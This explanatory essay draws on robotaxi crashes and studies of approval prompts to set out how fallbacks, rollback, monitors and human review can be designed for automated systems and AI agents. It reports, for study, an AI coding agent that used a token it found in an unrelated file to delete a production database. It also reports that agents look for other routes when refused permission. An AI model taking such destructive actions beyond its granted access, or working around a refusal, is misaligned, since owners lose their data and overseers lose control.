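At 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars set off. A woman walked into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to work out what happened next, and published a redacted version of the firm's report (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman,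 2024) combines the report's several timelines into one.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
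| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The woman survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled. Exponent thought the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her. Koopman is more critical of the robotaxi, because it had more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, and braking the instant she landed there would have avoided the impact.

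Cruise's software chose its response to a collision from the type of object, the part of the car that was hit and the likely severity. In this crash, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but a side impact led the car to pull over into the outermost lane. Exponent found several errors behind the choice:

- The software had the wrong position for the woman, so it mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. The car's own body hid much of her from its lidar at close range.
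- The car was already in the outermost lane, but Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software treated the car's position as unacceptable.
- A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

The robotaxi had lost track of the pedestrian before it hit her, and its software then used the same faulty track to choose the fallback. Changes in an object's label, a major factor in the Tempe crash, did not affect this choice, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person.

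That makes the design harder to defend, because the software let the car move while assuming that the car might have hit someone. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for a remote worker to assess the scene. This rule would have worked despite the software's errors about the impact and the lane, because it doesn't depend on getting either right. Remote workers connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

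A check based on the wheel sensors eventually stopped the car. The software classified the spinning wheel as a vehicle fault, not as a sign that the car had hit a person. The check didn't use the cameras, the lidar or the map, so errors in those couldn't stop it from working. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed the quick pull-over after the public criticized its cars for blocking traffic. This is a guess, since the published report gives no reason for the pull-over beyond reaching a minimal risk condition.

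In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash. The chance of such a collision happening by then was about 39% if the rate was one per 10 million miles and about 5% if it was one per 100 million, so the higher rate is easier to believe.

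Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, notes that Cruise had since stopped operating, so there is little evidence of how well the update works on the road.

### When stopping was the problem

Staying put would have spared the pedestrian in San Francisco further injury, but two years later it caused trouble in the same city. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some stopped in junctions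 while waiting.

In March 2026, The Voice of San Francisco reported on a city hearing about the December power outage. Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages among the just over 800 cars that had entered the affected area, and the company had about 70 remote assistants. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages as cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the outage.

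A short wait for confirmation does little harm when one car is at one dark junction, but in a power cut hundreds of cars need confirmation at once, and each waiting car is in the way of others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers may have needed to free them in a particular order. Smith also speculated that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests.

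Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it relies more on the car's own judgement, which the confirmations were meant to check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that this judgement is good, though Waymo doesn't say how many of them a remote worker had confirmed.

Waiting can also use up power the vehicle needs. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours.

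### What a minimal risk condition leaves open

Koopman points out that, despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" need not carry the lowest possible risk. The SAE standard that defines the term requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Smith has long argued that the definition should set a minimum requirement. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and not at Level 4.

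No single stopping place can be right every time, because the best choice depends on facts that the car may have wrong. A designer can compare what each fallback would do if the car's picture of the scene were right and if it were wrong. After a collision, the comparison looks like this:

| | Someone is under the car | Nobody is under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | No further dragging | Blocks a lane for a few minutes |
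| Pull over | Drags the person | Clears the lane |

If dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should pull over only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.01%. After hitting what may be a person, the car can't establish that the chance is that low if its sensors have lost track of what it hit.

The harm from staying put at a dark junction grows with every minute and every extra car, while human drivers routinely cross such junctions carefully. A rule to always stop doesn't account for that growing harm, and a rule to always clear the road depends on the car knowing what is around it. It is usually better to start with the fallback that does the least damage if the car is mistaken, and to limit how long it can last.

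Cruise already had five levels of fallback for faulty equipment, which required less of the car as it became less capable. A car with a minor fault could keep working for the rest of the day. With more serious faults, it would finish its trip under tighter limits, pull over, or slow to a stop away from junctions. At the worst level, it would stop quickly in its lane.

That is a good principle, but these levels depended on finding a malfunction. Exponent found that the car was not in a degraded state just before the crash. Its equipment was working, but its representation of the street was wrong. An agent's monitor should therefore take into account not only which tools still work, but also how much each fallback relies on the agent's judgement.

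### An agent that chose its own repair

An agent can make Cruise's mistake whenever it decides for itself how to fix a problem. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, lost its production database this way. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the loss to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

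The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and hadn't realised that it could also delete volumes.

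The mismatched credentials were a sign that the agent might have misunderstood the system. It chose a fix without finding out whether it had, assuming that the deletion would affect only staging. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. The borrowed token and the delete command are stronger evidence than this account, and a monitor could have acted on either before the command ran.

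When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. He had spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered the data. Railway had kept separate copies offsite, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

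The two accounts disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a more limited token. Crane says Railway didn't offer one, while Abdelwahab says it did but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. They agree that the command deleted the volume immediately. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface the agent used had no such delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week later, announced that the interface now has the same 48-hour delay.

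### Six fallbacks, from asking to shutting down

Developers can prepare several fallbacks, listed here roughly from least to most severe. The monitor's software should choose among them using fixed rules and the tool log, because whatever caused the agent's error may also make it choose badly.

| Fallback | What it needs in advance | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person | Someone available, and a safe point at which to wait | Nobody answers in time |
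| Retry with fresh information | A source outside the agent's context, and a way to recognise repeated actions | The agent repeats something that had already worked |
| Read-only mode | Credentials that cannot change anything | Half-finished work stays half-finished |
| Pause | Saved state and a time limit | Sessions expire, or others wait for the agent |
| Undo | Checkpoints, transactions or prepared reverse actions | Some effects have already reached the outside world |
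| Shut down | A switch the agent cannot reach, and credentials that someone can cancel | The system stays in whatever state the agent left it |

Asking for help can fail for agents as it did for Waymo. Suppose a shared service breaks and 500 agents send requests at once. If ten engineers each need two minutes per request, the last agent waits 100 minutes. Every request therefore needs a default action in case no answer comes, such as switching to read-only mode.

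Retrying often does harm. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that wrote blocks of code to change records in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Sometimes a block failed after some of its changes had gone through, and the agent rewrote the block and continued. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After weighting the sample, they estimated the rate at 24.6%.

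Two thirds of those harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rest deleted user data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A check for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harm. Before retrying, the agent's software should therefore look up what the failed attempt changed. It can also attach a unique identifier to each operation, so the receiving service ignores a second request with the same identifier. This prevents duplicate orders but not orders for the wrong product.

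A developer can compare retrying with other responses by freezing a failed run and trying each response from that point, as *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) does. The paper warns that two models may agree on which responses work only because they fail in the same places.

Read-only mode lets the agent keep investigating while preventing further changes. Developers should enforce it through the agent's credentials rather than through written instructions. They also need to remove stray tokens. At PocketOS, even a read-only credential would have failed, because the agent found a more powerful one on the same machine. Web requests need restricting too, since an agent that can only read may still send what it reads to somebody else.

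Pausing keeps the agent's work, but things the agent relies on may change during the pause. For example, a file may be edited or a login may expire. When the agent resumes, it should recheck anything its next action depends on. If the pause reaches its time limit, the monitor should switch to another fallback that the developer chose in advance.

Shutting down an agent should cancel its credentials as well as stop the model. Otherwise, a script the agent has already started may keep deleting files.

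### What undoing can and cannot restore

There are three common ways to undo an agent's work. A transaction groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an earlier state. A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier action, as a refund reverses a payment.

*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) tested checkpoints after tool failures. Rollback returned the conversation and the tools to the start of the interrupted turn. Resuming kept the error notice and restored the tools to their state just before the failed call. Restarting began the whole task again. For each type of failure late in a task, one version of rollback completed 27 of 30 goals correctly and another completed 29. The next table shows the energy the first version saved per successful goal, with 95% confidence intervals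 in brackets.

| Comparison | After an early failure | After a late failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback instead of restarting | 2.9% (−9.7% to 13.2%) | 20.2% (6.8% to 31.2%) |
| Rollback instead of resuming | 22.5% (1.1% to 42.6%) | 3.6% (−21.0% to 24.5%) |

Rollback had no clear advantage over restarting early in a task, when restarting wastes little work. Restarting late in a task throws away much more. On average, rollback used 6.5% more energy than whichever option used the least in each situation, so it is a reasonable default for a developer who wants a single rule. These results are for one main model, and they depend on being able to restore the tools.

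Rollback can also help when the agent has changed nothing. In one example from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent kept trying to read a spreadsheet with tools that weren't installed, and even repeated a command and got the same output. A separate reviewer detected that the agent had stopped learning and sent it back to an earlier checkpoint with a note about what had gone wrong. The agent then extracted the evidence with ordinary shell commands. The rollback helped mainly by removing four failed attempts from the agent's context.

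The software must roll back the agent's context and its environment together. If it restores only the files, the agent may act as if its edits still exist. If it restores only the context, the agent may make the same edits twice. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both and keeps a memory of failed attempts so that the agent doesn't just repeat them. The checkpoint must also come from before the mistake. In the staging-server example, a checkpoint from step 8 would restore the assumption that db-04 was a staging server.

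Undo works least well once an action's effects have left the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several recovery systems and concludes that none removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached outside services. One of them, Cordon, reduces the problem by holding outgoing actions in a queue until the whole task passes its checks. An email still in the queue is easy to cancel, but holding the email doesn't work if the task needs the recipient's reply before it can continue.

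Rollback can also create problems. An agent that returns to a point before a payment may pay again, or regain a permission it already used up. The ACRFence system keeps a separate log of irreversible effects. After a rollback, it either reuses the recorded result or treats the agent's new course as a separate branch.

The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers often propose rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work. It recommends measuring how often recovery succeeds, how much recent work it loses and what resources it uses. It also points out that a restored system can look correct even though an outside action has happened twice.

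An agent can undo a deletion only if there is a backup to restore. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the Railway user johanstivenrengifo reported that an agent asked to analyse a connection error deleted the database and set up an empty one, and had no backup to restore. Nobody has corroborated the report, but developers can check for the same gap by restoring a backup before they give an agent permission to delete.

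### A migration interrupted halfway

Suppose a shop stores each customer's credit in dollars, and a new version of its website needs the amounts in cents. An agent has to multiply a million balances by 100, in ten batches of 100,000. Six batches finish, but the connection drops during the seventh and the monitor raises an alarm. A customer with $25 of credit now has a balance of either 25 or 2,500 in the database, which doesn't show the unit.

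| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Shut down the agent and leave the old website running | At least 600,000 customers seem to have 100 times their real credit |
| Switch to the new website | At least 300,000 customers see 25 cents for every $25 |
| Restart from the first batch | At least 600,000 balances are multiplied twice |
| Resume with the seventh batch | Correct only if that batch had not already gone through |
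| Restore a copy from before the migration | Customers get back credit that they have spent since |

The shop should first stop customers from spending credit, while leaving the rest of the website open. Pausing only the agent isn't enough, because customers can still act on the wrong balances. The software then has to check whether the seventh batch went through. The agent can't determine this, because the connection may have dropped before the database made the changes or just after.

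A log inside the database can solve this. If each batch and its log entry belong to the same transaction, the database saves both or neither. The software can then read the log and resume with the right batch, if the conversion itself was correct.

Purchases made after the conversion make it harder to reverse. Suppose the agent converts a customer's $25 credit from 25 to 2,500, and the customer then spends $10 on the old website. The website subtracts 10 from 2,500, leaving 2,490. Dividing by 100 gives $24.90, but the customer should have $15. To correct the balance, the shop has to use its sales records to add back the 10, divide the restored 2,500 by 100, and then subtract the $10 purchase from the resulting $25.

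Running the whole migration as a single transaction would avoid the mixed units, because the database would undo every change if the connection dropped. However, customers might be unable to spend credit until it finished, which may be acceptable for ten minutes at night but not for three hours on a busy afternoon.

The safer plan is to put the amounts in cents in a new column and leave the old column alone. The old website keeps working throughout, so the agent can stop at any point without affecting customers. Purchases during the migration change only the old column, so the software has to update any amounts in the new column that no longer match. It should briefly block purchases with credit while it compares the columns one last time and switches to the new website. The shop can delete the old column weeks later, as a separate task that requires a fresh backup.

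## Handing the decision to a person

Asking a person is the mildest fallback, and Uber, Ford and Waymo all relied on it. The Uber operator's phone was streaming a television show, the Ford driver was probably looking at her phone, and a remote Waymo worker gave the car the wrong answer.

### The operator in Tempe

The operator of the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had supervised the software on the same route 73 times, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance in late 2017. On the night of the crash, her phone streamed a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB calculated from video of her that she looked down towards the phone for nearly 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving. In the just under three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven times for at least 3 seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road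 where the car hit Herzberg on its next lap.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to take, and cut the crew to one so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB also thought that the second person had reminded the first to watch the road.

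Every Uber car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so the company could have checked what its operators were doing. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash. When so few checks find so many violations, the problem is probably the job itself, and replacing the people who do it won't help much.

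### Why people stop watching

The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Researchers have found the same decline in vigilance among air traffic controllers, pilots and people monitoring simulated industrial plants. The decline is greater when the automation is more reliable, because people who rarely see a system fail stop expecting it to.

Two laboratory experiments that the NTSB cites show that people are worse at spotting hazards they don't expect. When half of the driving clips contained a hazard, people could usually detect it from less than half a second of footage. When only 1% of clips contained one, people who got a brief look missed 57% of the hazards, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. Someone who reviews an agent's commands may see a harmful one far less than 1% of the time.

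Drivers who know a system's limits can still stop watching the road. The driver in the San Antonio crash understood what BlueCruise could and couldn't do, according to the NTSB, but spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at a screen. The Board attributed this to distraction and overreliance on the automation. It also cites a study in which drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with a newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an older one from the same manufacturer. Owners of cars with such systems told researchers they thought it was safer to do other things with the automation on than when driving themselves.

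The Board's recommendations therefore put most of the responsibility on manufacturers. The Board asked NHTSA to require monitoring systems that warn drivers about accumulated short glances away from the road, which Ford's resetting timer could not do, and that distinguish a look at the road from a look at something held in front of it. These systems should also alert drivers sooner and in more than one way, such as with a sound and a message. Euro NCAP expects the first alert after 3 seconds, compared with Ford's 5.

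Uber made similar changes after the Tempe crash. It brought back the second person, limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift with a break after 2, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. The camera also sends a report to a supervisor, so no one has to decide to check.

### A phone in the line of sight

The Ford that crashed in Philadelphia had a camera to detect inattentive drivers. For the five seconds before the crash, it recorded that the driver was looking at the windshield. But a still image taken two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it.

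Investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model of car and asked him to look at a phone resting on top of the steering wheel. The system recorded that he was looking at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it can't capture anything between the wheel and the windshield.

The re-enactment shows only that the driver could have used her phone without triggering an alert. The NTSB called phone use only "likely", because she wasn't calling or texting and it could not examine the phone for other activity. She was driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the legal limit, so even a perfect gaze monitor might not have made her fit to take over.

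Ford's system tracked where the driver was looking because it could not measure attention. An approval prompt has the same weakness, since the software can record that someone clicked "approve" but not whether they understood what they were approving. Visible effort can also be a misleading sign of how well someone is checking the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

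### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

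The NTSB's preliminary account, published in March, does not explain the mistake or describe what the worker could see or how long they had to answer. The agency had apparently issued no further findings on the incident by early December. The problem extends beyond this one answer, since Waymo's cars had passed school buses in Austin at least 19 times, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. Reuters reported in November that NHTSA was examining whether Waymo's recall had worked.

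The wording of the question may have misled the worker. It combines two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. It also leaves out why the car had stopped. A clearer version would be "The car has detected flashing red lights and a stop arm on a school bus. Are they still active?", with "Can't tell" as a possible answer. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus by then, which may also have misled the worker, though the NTSB doesn't say whether the worker saw them.

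The car had made the right decision by itself, and asking a person made the outcome worse. If a person's answer can cancel a precaution, human review can add errors as well as catch them. Developers who add a review usually assume it can only catch errors, but they need to know how often it adds them.

### What people catch

Crash records are a biased sample of human supervision, because a collision that someone prevents rarely leads to an investigation. The NTSB's Tempe report doesn't count the crashes that Uber's operators avoided, so we can't calculate from it how often they failed. It mentions one operator who took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

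Neither Ford braked for the stationary cars it hit, but other drivers avoided them. In San Antonio, a driver just ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead swerved round the stopped cars, then lost control and hit the barriers.

Even the operator in Tempe responded to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash. The software signaled that it was handing over control, and 3 seconds later she took over. If an alert had sounded when the lidar first detected Herzberg, 5.2 seconds before impact, the same response time would have left 2.2 seconds, enough to stop with hard braking. One quick response is weak evidence, and she would also have needed time to find the hazard. Still, it suggests that a distracted person can be of some use if the alarm comes early and indicates a specific action.

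People make better decisions when the danger has paused. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, it stopped in its lane almost immediately. The NTSB reports that a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Cruise's remote workers in San Francisco had no chance to make that decision, because the car was already pulling over when they connected.

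### How people supervise agents

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9% of them.

The better evidence comes from Anthropic's test with 1,053 planted dangerous commands, in which its automated monitor blocked 89%. According to the software blog Hyrax, people reviewing the commands by hand blocked 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the test itself, and the result supported its decision to make the monitor the default. Testers may also take less care than people protecting their own files.

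Anthropic's engineers blame approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" over and over stop paying close attention. The drop from 17% to 5% fits that explanation, but fatigue accounts for only a small part of the misses. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed the other 874. Breaks and shorter sessions would therefore help only a little.

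One likely cause is that the prompts leave out information people need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary approval leads to a problem.

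People seem more willing to object when they can understand what they are approving. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Many of the plan rejections probably reflect taste or a change of mind, so 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger. But it suggests that users read the plans, which describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do.

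Supervision also changes with experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of a study by Anthropic, reports that people who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns. More experienced users interrupted it in around 9% and also approved more actions automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions.

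Experienced users may have learned to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which would be a sensible use of their attention. But some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals, because users who don't approve each step have to interrupt to stop an action they would otherwise have refused at the prompt. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, so it is a poor safeguard against a deletion that takes nine seconds, as the one at PocketOS did.

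### Asking less often

The easiest way to improve a person's attention is to stop asking them about actions that don't need their review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks actions that are always forbidden, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person only about the rest. It sorts actions by impact and reversibility, much as Partnership on AI's framework does.

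A sandbox confines an agent to an area where it can't do much harm, so the agent doesn't need to ask a person for approval as often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly, and Anthropic's engineers describe it as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

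An "always allow" button also reduces the number of prompts, but it gradually widens what the agent can do without anyone deciding that it should. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. A user who lets an agent delete anything in a temporary folder may regret it after a colleague puts the only copy of a contract there. A safer button would allow one kind of action on named files until the current task ends.

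When prompts are rarer, people also expect each one less, and could become worse at noticing a bad one. A company could counter this by planting requests that a careful reviewer should refuse, and automatically blocking any that the reviewer approves. If one prompt in 50 were planted, reviewers would have a reason to keep looking, and the company would learn how many planted requests they miss. The driving experiments suggest this would help, but none of these studies tried it with people who supervise agents.

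### Rewriting a deletion prompt

Suppose an insurance office asks an agent to free some disk space by clearing out old folders. The agent decides to delete every folder with "old" in its name, and a typical prompt appears:

> Allow this command?
>
> `find /srv/shared -maxdepth 1 -name "*old*" -exec rm -rf {} +`
>
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No

Someone who can read the command will see that it deletes old things, which is what the office wanted. But the word "household" also contains "old". A better prompt would make the mistake visible to someone who can't read the command at all:

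Suppose a person asks an agent to "free some space by clearing out old folders", and the agent proposes to permanently delete three folders (212 GB) from the office file server. The confirmation request shows that backup_old (140 GB) last changed in March 2023, website_old (51 GB) last changed in June 2024, and household_claims (21 GB) last changed today and was opened by six people this week. It warns that nobody can undo the deletion and that the latest backup does not include household_claims. It also discloses that whether any other programs use these folders has not been checked. The person can keep all three folders, choose folders to move to the archive for 30 days, or delete them permanently. If nobody answers, the folders stay where they are.

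The list of folders should come from the file system, not from the agent, which might describe all three as old backups. The software can get the list by running the search part of the command without the deletion. For a script such as setup.py, it could run the script on a copy of the files and list what changed. If it can't do that either, it should tell the person in the prompt that the effects are unknown.

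*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests showing whether an action is recoverable. An archive option goes further, because it frees the same space and gives the office a month to notice a mistake. The prompt also lists what nobody has checked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) identifies an agent's built-in assumptions as one difficulty people face when verifying its work.

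The prompt doesn't recommend an answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* also uses neutral prompts in its experiments. If the prompt recommended approval, tired or busy people would tend to follow it, which would defeat the purpose of asking them. Adding detail doesn't always help, because few people would find the same facts about household_claims in twenty pages of logs.

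A refusal needs as much care as an approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when they can't get permission. This is often useful, but if the user chooses "Keep all three", the refusal should apply to the folders whichever tool the agent uses next, not just to that one command.

### Deadlines and second checks

The deletion prompt has no deadline because the folders can wait, but when an agent is repairing a live payment service, every minute of waiting may lose sales. If the agent is allowed to take an action after ten minutes without a reply, nobody has approved that action. The person will sometimes be asleep, so the default for an unanswered request should be whatever the company would prefer in that case.

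A very quick answer can be a sign that the person didn't read the prompt. If the prompt takes 15 seconds to read and someone approves the deletion after one second, the software could hold it and ask again. But response time is only a proxy for attention, like the direction of a driver's gaze. A person can leave the prompt open for a minute while reading email, then approve it without looking.

The amount of checking should also depend on the answer. In Austin, "No" released the car from a precaution its own software had taken, so it should have had a second check, whereas "Yes" would have kept the car where it was and needed no confirmation. Under the same rule, anyone in the insurance office could stop a deletion immediately, but two people would have to approve a permanent one.

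When an action requires two approvals, either reviewer can stop it, just as either of two sensors can trigger a car's brakes. Fewer dangerous requests get through, but more safe ones have to wait. The delay is worthwhile for permanent deletions but not for renaming files.

The gain may be small in practice. At the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's test, two people working independently would block only 1 − 0.864² = 25% of dangerous commands. The figure would probably be lower if the second person could see that the first had approved. A second check that uses different evidence is better. For example, software can look up whether a backup contains household_claims, and a car can check whether it still detects a stop arm before it acts on the word "No".

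Second checks also take up people's time when they are busiest. During the San Francisco power cut, asking two remote workers about every dark junction would have made Waymo's backlog even longer. Staying still is not always the cautious answer either, since some of those waiting cars were blocking fire engines. The developer has to decide in advance which answer to each question carries more risk, and that may change with the situation. The riskier answer is "go" for a car beside a school bus, but it may be "stay" for a car in front of a fire station.

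## Recording, testing and confirming that a fix worked

The module that ran BlueCruise contained no record of the San Antonio crash. Investigators had no forward camera images and could not tell whether the car had sounded a collision warning, because only that module recorded warnings. The NTSB never established why the recording failed. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost electrical power before it could store the data, but police photographs showed the car's hazard lights flashing after the impact, so it still had some power.

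### What the recorders missed

Investigators of the two Ford crashes had to combine several recordings, all of them short or incomplete.

| Recorder or rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| BlueCruise module, San Antonio | Nothing |
| BlueCruise module, Philadelphia | The last 2 seconds |
| Driver-monitoring module, both cars | The last 5 seconds |
| Continuous BlueCruise telemetry, San Antonio | Part of the trip, ending 5 minutes 30 seconds before the crash |
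| Continuous BlueCruise telemetry, Philadelphia | None of the trip |
| US rule for crash recorders at the time | 5 seconds, with two readings a second and nothing about automation |
| US rule as amended in 2024 | 20 seconds, with ten readings a second and nothing about automation |
| European Union rule | 30 seconds, including the state of all accident-avoidance systems |

Two seconds of data was too little for investigators to work out how the car ahead of the Ford in Philadelphia had moved before it swerved round the stopped Hyundai. To retrieve the data, they needed help from Ford, which in turn needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system. Without that help, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

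A recording should be longer than the period covered by any check that someone may later want to test on it. Euro NCAP's rule on short glances covers 30 seconds of driving, so a 5-second recording is too short to test it. In the staging-server example, a log of the last five steps would begin at step 9. It would include two of the four changes in the agent's notes, but not the live payment keys that the agent found at step 5.

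Uber's log of the Tempe trip was far more complete, and Uber could also play back the sensor data for investigators. According to the NTSB, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. A company that stored only error messages would have had nothing to examine, because the software was working as designed.

### Why Tesla files most of the crash reports

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB asked for details. The car in Philadelphia had called 911 automatically, but the data it sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford's telemetry programs also did not transmit whether the airbags had deployed.

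Those delays matter because of NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required manufacturers to report certain crashes. For Level 2 systems, a company must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, led to a vehicle being towed, or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. The company now has five days to report, counted from when it learns of the crash.

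Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total. No other manufacturer reported more than 99, and Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83% of its crashes through telemetry, and its cars accounted for 95% of all telemetry-based reports. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes involving other manufacturers' cars.

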